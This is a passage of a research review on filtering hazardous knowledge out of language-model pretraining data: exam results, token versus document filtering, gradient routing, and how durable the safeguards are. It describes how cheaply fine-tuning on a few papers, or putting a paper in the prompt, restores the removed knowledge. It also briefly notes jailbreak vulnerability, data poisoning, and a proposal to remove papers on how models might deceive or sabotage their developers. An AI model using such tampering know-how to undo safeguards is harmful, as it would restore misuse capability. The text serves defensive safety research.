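A failed experiment gives some support to the second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected the misinformation to lower exam scores further, but it often raised them. False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. Part of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice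 exam may therefore come from test-taking skill.

Claude also wrote 1,000 questions outside the exam from paper abstracts, and the filtered model scored close to chance on them when it couldn't see the abstract. The abstracts came from the forget set, so this is not an independent check on what the filter targeted.

The strong filter did slightly worse than the weak one with the options shown and slightly better with them hidden. Both differences could be due to chance, so removing almost 4 million more annealing documents had no clear benefit.

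The mild filter, which sets the classifier's threshold at 0.5, is more informative. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models, reports its scores. The filter removed 0.94 percent of the web documents and 2.02 percent of the annealing documents. It removed about an eighth as many documents as the strong filter but produced about 60 percent of the strong filter's drop in exam scores. This is good evidence that the knowledge is concentrated in a small part of the corpus. A developer who wants the remaining 40 percent of the drop has to remove much more text.

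Unlearning can also produce low scores. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method mentioned earlier, brought the unfiltered model down to 29.5 percent on the repaired exam and 29.1 percent with the options hidden. A version with additional adversarial training reached 27.4 and 24.4 percent. Unlearning has the advantage of not requiring a new pretraining run. The argument for filtering is that its effect lasts longer when somebody trains the model further.

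### Web pages and the added papers

EleutherAI also released versions of the models from the end of the main pretraining stage, before annealing. These versions had not been trained on the papers and abstracts in the annealing mix, so they give a rough estimate of how much of the exam knowledge came from that collection.

With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36.1 percent before annealing and 36.3 percent after it, so the annealing mix, including the papers, barely raised the score. The filter's effect was also visible before annealing, when the model trained on strongly filtered web text scored 25.7 percent, more than 10 points below the unfiltered model.

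The multiple-choice scores are less one-sided. Annealing raised the unfiltered model's score on the repaired exam from 38.3 to 43.0 percent, and the gap between it and the filtered models grew from 5 points to between 8 and 9. Some of that gain may come from the many sample questions in the annealing mix, but the filtered models were trained on most of those too. The papers may therefore explain part of the wider gap, although with 868 questions a change of 3 or 4 points could also be due to chance.

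For this model, web text supplied most of the proxy knowledge that the exams could detect, so filtering only the paper collections would have removed little of it. But the web text included papers, which O'Brien and colleagues found in their audit to be a common source of likely proxy knowledge among the removed pages. Most of the added documents were also abstracts or short excerpts, so full articles might have taught the model more.

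A model trained on filtered web text and then on unfiltered papers would answer the question more directly. None of the 18 released models was trained that way, though anyone with enough computing power could train one from the filtered web model.

### The cost to other knowledge

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The 1.7-point drop is small but probably real, because MMLU has thousands of questions. The other general tests cover everyday physical tasks (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag). Both filters changed the PIQA and HellaSwag scores by less than a point.

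Nearly all of the weakly filtered model's advantage in the general average comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 54.1 percent and the unfiltered model scored 47.1. This does not show that the filter improved the model, because LAMBADA scores moved a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. Annealing alone cut the unfiltered model's score from 63.0 to 47.1 percent, and some extra training on multiple-choice questions raised it by almost 10 points.

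MMLU also tests little biology, the subject closest to the filter's target. Only four of its 57 topics are in biology or medical genetics. If a filter lowered the model's score by 10 points in each of those four and nowhere else, the average over all topics would fall by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filters' effects on general performance as minor, including on their separate test of school and college biology. But school biology is mostly textbook material that appears in very many documents, so it should be the easiest part of the subject to keep.

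The models also had less knowledge for a filter to remove than a typical product would. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original exam, to save their remaining budget for more filtering experiments. That model reached 52.8 percent, while OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scores 67.3 percent on the same questions and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scores 72.4 percent. A filter could have a larger effect on a better-trained model, or such a model might infer more of the missing material from the text that remained.

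### Anthropic's result on the same scale

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each set. They describe the models' size as "medium" and give no parameter count. On the WMDP exam's questions about CBRN weapons, accuracy was 33.7 percent without filtering and 30.8 percent with it, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure.

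Their headline result is a reduction of 33 percent, which is easy to misread, since the score itself fell by less than 3 points. They measure the reduction against the part of the score that exceeds guessing:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}$$

The unfiltered model's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points above chance. The filtered model's was 2.9 points lower, a loss of a third of that margin. Measuring against chance is sensible because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25 percent.

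The researchers tested five harmless abilities: chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the whole of MMLU, mathematics, computer code and prose. They measured code and prose by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. At the threshold they chose, none of the five abilities got significantly worse. The mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. When they made the filter more aggressive, chemistry and biology declined most, as expected of the subjects closest to the filter's target.

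They picked this threshold after seeing the results, so luck on those tests may make it look somewhat better than it is.

The same formula can be applied to the scores of O'Brien and colleagues.

| Filter and exam | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CBRN questions | 33.7 | 30.8 | 33% |
| Weak filter, repaired exam | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50% |
| Strong filter, repaired exam | 43.0 | 35.4 | 42% |
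| Weak filter, original exam | 52.8 | 41.2 | 42% |
| Strong filter, original exam | 52.8 | 39.9 | 46% |
| Weak filter, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 84% |
| Strong filter, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | all |

Anthropic's figure of a third is probably best compared with the weak filter's 42 percent on the original exam, rather than its half on the repaired exam, because Chen and colleagues don't mention removing guessable questions. The choice of exam affects the result more than the choice of study does. By this measure, the same weak filter removed between 42 and 84 percent of the model's knowledge, depending on the exam.

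Chance could also explain the difference from Anthropic's result. The weak filter scored 34 percent on the repaired exam, but with 868 questions, a true score of 37 percent is within the margin of error. The share removed would then be a third, the same as Anthropic's.

Even a large and certain difference wouldn't show which filter was better. O'Brien and colleagues targeted one area of biology, while Chen and colleagues targeted information about four kinds of weapon. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored so low on the subject that there were fewer than 9 points to remove. Chen and colleagues don't report how many documents their filter took out, so readers can't compare how much ordinary text the two filters removed.

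Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work at EleutherAI, is encouraged that two teams reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that these results are harder to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and calls for more public research. A reader replied that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, since one that understood chemistry and biology well should be able to work out the rest.

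A capable model could deduce why a procedure works, or suggest a sensible next step, without having read the paper. It could not deduce how a particular experiment turned out from general understanding alone, and many of the facts in research papers are of that kind. The exam mostly tests recall, so a filter could lower a model's score and still do little to limit its ability to reason its way to an answer. Neither study tested models strong enough to show how much this matters.

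### Why removing toxic text has worked less well

Developers filtered insults, threats and other toxic text from training data before anyone tried filtering out biology, and the earlier results were less encouraging. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text they had scored from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They worried that deleting every harmful page would remove valuable information, so they had a language model rewrite many of those pages. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

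They also turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and tagged harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid producing similar text. With all these measures combined, the success rate of attempts to get harmful output fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much removing text contributed.

Filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after both had learned to refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this finding to Maini and colleagues and to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li and three coauthors. Maini's and Li's teams both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it, much as people who have never heard of phishing are more likely to fall for it.

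O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one filtered and one not, on 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The filtered model held up only slightly better after further training and was much more vulnerable to one type of manipulative prompt. The two models did about equally well on general tests.

This contrast led O'Brien and colleagues to separate precise knowledge from *propensities*, or general tendencies in how a model behaves. A model needs no special information to be rude. It learns plenty of insults if it is trained on novels, news and court reports, and a filter can't remove everything that could teach it to be hostile. Agreeing to a harmful request likewise takes only a tendency to comply. But a model can't state the result of an obscure experiment unless it has been given a description of the experiment or can work the result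 out.

The distinction between knowledge and behavior is plausible. The mild filter's results fit the part about knowledge, since removing about 1 percent of the web documents and 2 percent of the annealing documents had a large effect. The evidence for the part about behavior is weaker. The toxicity models were a quarter of the size of the biology models, other researchers had filtered their data in a different way, and the tests measured compliance rather than factual knowledge. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. A fairer test would be to train models of the same size on versions of one corpus, one filtered for toxicity and another for biology, and measure knowledge and behavior in each model.

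To help with many harmful requests, such as a cyberattack, a model must be willing to help and know how. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filter can make the help worse without making the model more likely to refuse. Refusal has to come from what the developer adds to the training data, and the timing of those additions seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports benefits from introducing safety-oriented text early, either at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

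Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models both less capable of such behavior and less inclined toward it. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filtering is much more likely to reduce the capability than the inclination.

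## Filtering single words, the effect of model size, and mislabelled text

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. kept or removed whole documents. In their tests on medical text, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did. Both methods worked better in larger models. How much developers can rely on these results depends on how accurately a filter labels text and whether findings from small models hold for much larger ones.

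### Why whole documents are a coarse unit

An otherwise useful document can contain an unwanted passage. Rathi and Radford found that most documents in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages they trained on, are mixed in this way. Their token classifier detected some medical text in about 77 percent of the documents, but only 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged just 18 percent, so a document filter would have left some medical text in at least 59 percent of all documents. About half of the tokens it removed would not have been medical.

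Much of what filtering leaves in is presumably trivial, such as a mention of somebody's fever. But models can learn from fragments. In 2019, Radford and other OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which quoted a little French, and found that it had learned some basic French.

### How token filtering works

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed text with a label on every medical token. They produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. Theirs was made for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They had two Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, then kept 600 of those. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600. The label then spread to any neighboring token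 that activated at least one of them even weakly, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a far smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one processing the text from left to right and the other from right to left. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a term because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

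The filter can then treat the labeled tokens in two ways. Take the sentence "The baker kept the poolish at 12 degrees and retired in 1987", and suppose the classifier labeled the words from "kept" to "degrees". With *loss masking*, those words stay in the text and help the model predict later words such as "retired", but the model isn't trained to predict the labeled words. With *removal*, the software also replaces each labeled word with a blank. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, though the model may still learn something about poolish from it. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

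### The cost to biology

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on held-out papers. For any given rise in medical loss, the token filter raised biology loss less than the document filter did.

Glarou and Jaggi later trained models of four sizes with each kind of filter. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

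| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

The token filter raised the loss on both medical and biology text about twice as much as the other filter did. With either filter, the biology loss rose by a quarter to a third as much as the medical loss, so in this experiment the token filter was stronger but no more selective.

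This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal removal. To match the token filter, Glarou and Jaggi's document filter would have had to remove many more documents, and the additional ones would have contained less medicine and more of everything else. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't train a model on data filtered that heavily, so the claim that token filtering spares biology still depends on Rathi and Radford's experiments.

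### Measuring lost knowledge in compute

It is hard to say whether a rise in loss of 0.5 is a lot. Rathi and Radford therefore converted losses into training compute:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here C_filtered is the compute spent on the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

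For example, suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have losses on medical text of 4.0, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.6. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so filtering has slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 100.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medicine with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with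 22 million parameters would, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million.

I would not take the figure of 7,000 too literally.

 

Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown factor. On the invented curve above, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 50 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 17 percent higher. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the comparison with a 22-million-parameter model probably relies on extending the curve beyond the measured points. The measure also favors token filtering, because that method raises the loss on medical words almost by design.

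By the same measure, the filter was about a tenth as effective when Rathi and Radford did not start masking until 40 percent of the way through training. A developer who filters only the annealing mix, where papers are easiest to find, would probably get much less benefit than one who filters from the start.

### Exams, open questions and refusals

Exams are a fairer comparison of the two kinds of filter. After practice on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on both the Indian and the US medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities were largely unaffected, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the US exam and on medical questions from MMLU, but the difference was far smaller than that between 7,000 and 30. However, once a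 model is guessing, losing more knowledge doesn't lower its score.

Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers 10 to 20 times less correct. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and others gave fluent but entirely false answers. A developer would much rather have such a model decline to answer.

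In the work on toxic text, filtering sometimes made models harder to control. To test for the same problem, the researchers trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

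Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easy when the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to refuse because it consists largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medical from nonmedical text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse the entire subject that was filtered out, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another.

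### Missed and mislabeled text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, damage to text quality and filtering errors among the reasons large datasets are hard to filter. Documents that filters miss may matter more as models grow. Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from each exposure to a fact, so it may need fewer documents to learn a fact.

At the same error rate, a filter also misses more documents in a larger corpus. A filter that misses 1 percent of unwanted documents leaves 100 behind if the corpus contains 10,000 of them, and 1,000 if it contains 100,000. *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the number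 of documents needed to teach a model a fact also stayed constant, a filter for a corpus ten times as large would need a miss rate one tenth as high. But attackers design their documents to have an effect, and a web page that the filter missed may teach a model much less.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier agreed with 89 percent of the reference labels to begin with. If a share r of its labels flips, the error rate becomes

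$$e = 1 - 0.89\,(1 - r) - 0.11\,r$$

where the last term accounts for flips that happen to correct a mistake. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. Small increases of this kind made the filter much less effective, while further errors mattered less once the labels were already poor.

Their remedy is to set a stricter threshold, so the filter removes more text. Even a mediocre classifier tends to score unwanted text higher than other text, so a strict enough filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on every other subject. A large model can then learn those subjects from what remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering moved the results toward high loss on medical text and low loss on other text as model size increased. It also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

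The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, but they don't report testing strict thresholds on the deliberately corrupted labels. They did find that a token classifier can learn from crude labels. One trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. In another test, a token classifier became more accurate than the weak classifier that had supplied its training labels, whereas a document classifier did not.

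### Confining a subject to a removable part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with missed documents in another way. The model trains on the unwanted text, but the training software directs what it learns into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. (A gradient is the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight.)

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. To remove knowledge of biology, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in every layer of the network, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each word further. Training on text labeled as biology changed only these reserved weights. For some of the text labeled as other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. All remaining text trained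 the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

A biology article without the right label can change any weight in the network. But once the reserved part has begun to specialize, such an article should mostly change that part, because that part is already the most involved in predicting biology. The researchers tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabeled Spanish stories changed the reserved weights much more than English stories did.

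They also measured how much knowledge spread to the rest of the network. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. With an ordinary filter, the model learns from all the text that the filter misses. The share that spread fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the models were tiny and trained on simple stories.

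The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's own automatic classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result, with negative numbers meaning it would need more.

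| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

For biology, these figures amount to slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did much less damage to the neighboring subjects than the strict filter. But it slowed the learning of general knowledge, a penalty that the paper gives as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because the training freed up by filtering went to it.

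The weak filter also seems like a good tradeoff here, since it removed nearly as much biology with a loss of only 7 percent in the neighboring subjects. Whether removing the last few percent of biology justifies a greater loss depends on what a model could still do with them, which can't be determined from models this small.

A developer with unreliable labels can therefore filter more strictly or confine the subject to a removable part of the network. Stricter filtering works with an ordinary network but discards useful text. Selective Gradient Masking, which confines the subject, keeps that text but slows learning and complicates training. The Wikipedia test compared the two methods on the same data. Its strict filter removed whole neighboring topics, whereas Rathi and Radford tightened a classifier's threshold.

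Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method that adds a small separate module to each layer for every restricted subject. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the text for the first three came from scientific papers and reports. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training a second model.

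The researchers also removed half of the labels in a test with an 800-million-parameter model. The filtered model then predicted the unwanted subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85 percent of its training, so the filter had achieved very little. With the modules switched off, the figure was 60 percent, which is clearly better but still a slowdown of less than twofold, far below Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold. One likely reason is that the four subjects together made up only about 1 percent of the corpus, so the unfiltered model hadn't learned them very deeply either. The test texts also contained many ordinary words that a model can learn to predict from other sources. Hazardous knowledge is probably rare in a corpus too, so slowdowns measured on medicine may be a poor guide to it.

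### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same trend for document filtering across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. The modules closely matched filtering at every size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reported a similar trend in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters.

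Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model that trains on virology papers mostly learns grammar and common words, which it could have learned from any text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of what it learns from the papers is virology, which it would miss if they were filtered out.

Glarou and Jaggi's results are less clear. Their document filter raised the medical loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, so its effect didn't grow with model size. The effect of their token filter did grow, but they also made that filter stricter for the largest model. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since a constant gap in loss counts as a larger slowdown in a larger model. On the invented curve, a gap that equals a slowdown of 100 at 1,000 units of compute equals a slowdown of only about 66 at 100 units.

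All of these models are far smaller than current leading ones. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes, but Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters, 14 times as many as Roland and colleagues' largest model. The difference in training text is even larger. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model trained on about 100 billion tokens, whereas Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion. Roland and colleagues also did only one training run at each of their two largest sizes.

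Greater scale may also change how filtering affects a model's general performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that select for quality, not safety, and reports that with enough compute a model does best when trained on unfiltered text. A developer at that scale would have less reason to expect safety filtering to improve the model's other capabilities.

The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also treats as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters, which would require training a filtered and an unfiltered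 model at each new size.

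## Whether removed knowledge comes back

Most of the scores so far are for models as their developers released them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further or ask it questions with a paper in the prompt. Filtered language models resist further training much better than unlearned ones do, but filtering hardly helps when a paper is in the prompt. In models that process protein sequences instead of prose, less than $80 of computing restored the removed ability.

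### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues further trained their finished models on the forget set, the papers behind the biology exam, for a total of about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected after training, and were the most resistant in all but one tampering test. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

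Before this test, circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering on one measure, because it brought scores on the repaired exam lower. A developer who compared the two methods only at release could easily have chosen circuit breaking, which fails sooner.

The researchers also continued training on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The filtered models' exam scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. General encyclopedia articles are very unlikely to have taught a model the details of the exam's subject, so the models treated with circuit breaking had presumably kept the knowledge. This is the study's clearest evidence that filtered models lack the knowledge and aren't just failing to show it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released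 models and dispute that missing knowledge explains their durability.

The Wikipedia result matters in practice because organizations routinely adapt open models to their own documents. If unlearning were the safeguard, a hospital that trained a model on its paperwork might accidentally restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and then pass the model on.

O'Brien and colleagues stopped testing at 300 million tokens, so their experiment can't show how the models would respond to more training. They present that figure as an amount of training that their models withstood, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cites it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues add that tests like theirs set only a lower limit on the worst case, since someone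 else might find a more effective way to draw out the knowledge.

### What the durability is worth

Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text on which the models originally trained. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They write that anyone able to do a little further training can almost certainly do much more, and that the extra computing costs almost nothing.

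They think the obstacle would be getting good data. They infer from the $200,000 spent on WMDP that a comparable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. A collection of truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble, because fewer people know what belongs in it.

The Institute's paper estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, provided that a suitable dataset is available. It acknowledges that such a dataset may not always be available, and that some people who might want to reverse the safeguard currently lack the skill to retrain a language model.

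The two papers agree that computing is cheap but disagree about how much protection the data provides. There is little evidence on this second point. The $200,000 also paid for thousands of exam questions in three fields, so it is a poor guide to the price of a set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

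A filter on an open-weight model has to hold against the most capable person who wants to remove it, because weights are easy to copy. Such a person can easily spend $100 on computing. The data arguably matters more than its price suggests, because anyone who can tell which papers a model needs already knows much of what the model could tell them. The people best able to restore the knowledge may therefore gain least from it, but if one capable group released a restored model, novices would benefit without having to pick out any papers.

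### A less flattering measurement in medicine

Glarou and Jaggi instead measured durability by counting how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They also tested two additions to filtering, unlearning after pretraining and *suppression*. Suppression, their name for the extra step mentioned earlier, pushes the model away from medical text at intervals throughout pretraining.

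| Parameters | Filtering alone | With unlearning afterward | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

100,000 tokens is fewer than twenty articles of the length found in the WMDP forget set, and about a three-thousandth of the amount in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them is not alarming on its own.

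They almost certainly don't. Loss on medical papers partly reflects their style and format, which a model can probably pick up from its first few articles but which an exam on specific facts doesn't reward. The unfiltered models that served as the target were also small and had trained on little text, so they can't have known much medicine, and a filtered model had less to catch up on. Still, the result is a reason not to quote 300 million tokens as a general property of filtering. The figure depends on the subject and the test, and probably also on how complete the filter was.

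Comparing the columns is more useful because they all use the same measure. At the largest size, adding unlearning to a filtered model made it about one and a half times as durable. Suppression made it twenty times as durable, and the advantage grew with model size. On medical exam questions, too, the suppressed models were still behind the filtered ones at the end of the test.

Suppression modestly worsened performance outside medicine. In the largest model, it raised loss on the correct answers to biology questions by 0.59 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. On general questions, the increases were 0.16 and 0.03. Two million tokens is also a small amount, about a hundredth of a percent of that model's pretraining text. The experiment gives some support to the view that the timing of a safeguard matters, because with the same broad aim of making the model bad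 at medicine, the effect lasted far longer when Glarou and Jaggi pursued it during pretraining.

### When the paper is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the fact is in its prompt. On 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models scored close to chance without the paper's abstract, but when given the abstract they did well, as did the unfiltered model.

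This result was close to inevitable, because the researchers had asked for questions that a layperson could easily answer with the abstract in hand. Any model that reads English competently should pass. The test confirms that filtering doesn't impair reading ability, but it is less informative about harder uses of the literature. A full paper assumes background that a filtered model may lack, and papers on the same subject may disagree in ways that only a specialist would notice. A model ignorant of a field may also not know what to search for. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any of this, so filtering could still somewhat hinder a model that has access to the literature.

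The finding still complicates the argument for filtering. The case for removing papers is strongest for precise facts that few documents contain, because a model can't learn them elsewhere. Those are also the facts people look up with search engines. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search, can look up a result that was left out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which models with retrieval tools often failed to behave safely. As more models search the web themselves, what they learned in pretraining will matter less, at least for openly published information.

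One of the two replies from O'Brien and colleagues is that the user could run the same search as the model. If the information is easy to find, a model that fetches it adds little to what the user could have done alone.

That answer is fair when the user only needs a fact, but it works less well when the user can't understand the paper. Filtering was partly meant to keep a model from explaining such a paper to a novice, and a model given the text may still be able to explain it. Trials of the kind described earlier could measure how much this adds to a novice's abilities, but so far they haven't included filtered models.

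A company that keeps its weights private could also store dual-use material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues' removable modules serve the same purpose, but a database is easier to correct or extend because it requires no retraining.

The arrangement works only if the model can't get the same papers another way. If its ordinary web search reaches open-access journals, the company would have to screen the search results too. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because whoever downloads the model decides what it can read.

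### Filtering as one layer

O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking made models more resistant to several kinds of attack, but no combination worked in every test.

Safety engineers usually combine several imperfect safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, treats filtering this way, as one of five current practices. It groups filtering with post-training methods as changes to the model. Monitoring and access controls apply during deployment, and evaluations before release inform the decision whether to deploy. Developers of an open-weight model can rely only on filtering, post-training methods and whatever the evaluations revealed before release.

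Durability tests can also help measure what a closed model knows. A model that fails an exam may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not show it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that a model probably lacks an ability if many different kinds of tampering fail to bring it out. A company could run such tests privately and use the results to help argue that a model is safe to deploy.

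### Genomes and proteins

Developers also withhold some biological sequences from training data. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein language model learns from millions of these strings much as an ordinary model learns from prose. Other models train on genomes. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect organisms such as animals, plants and humans. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, which made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm elsewhere.

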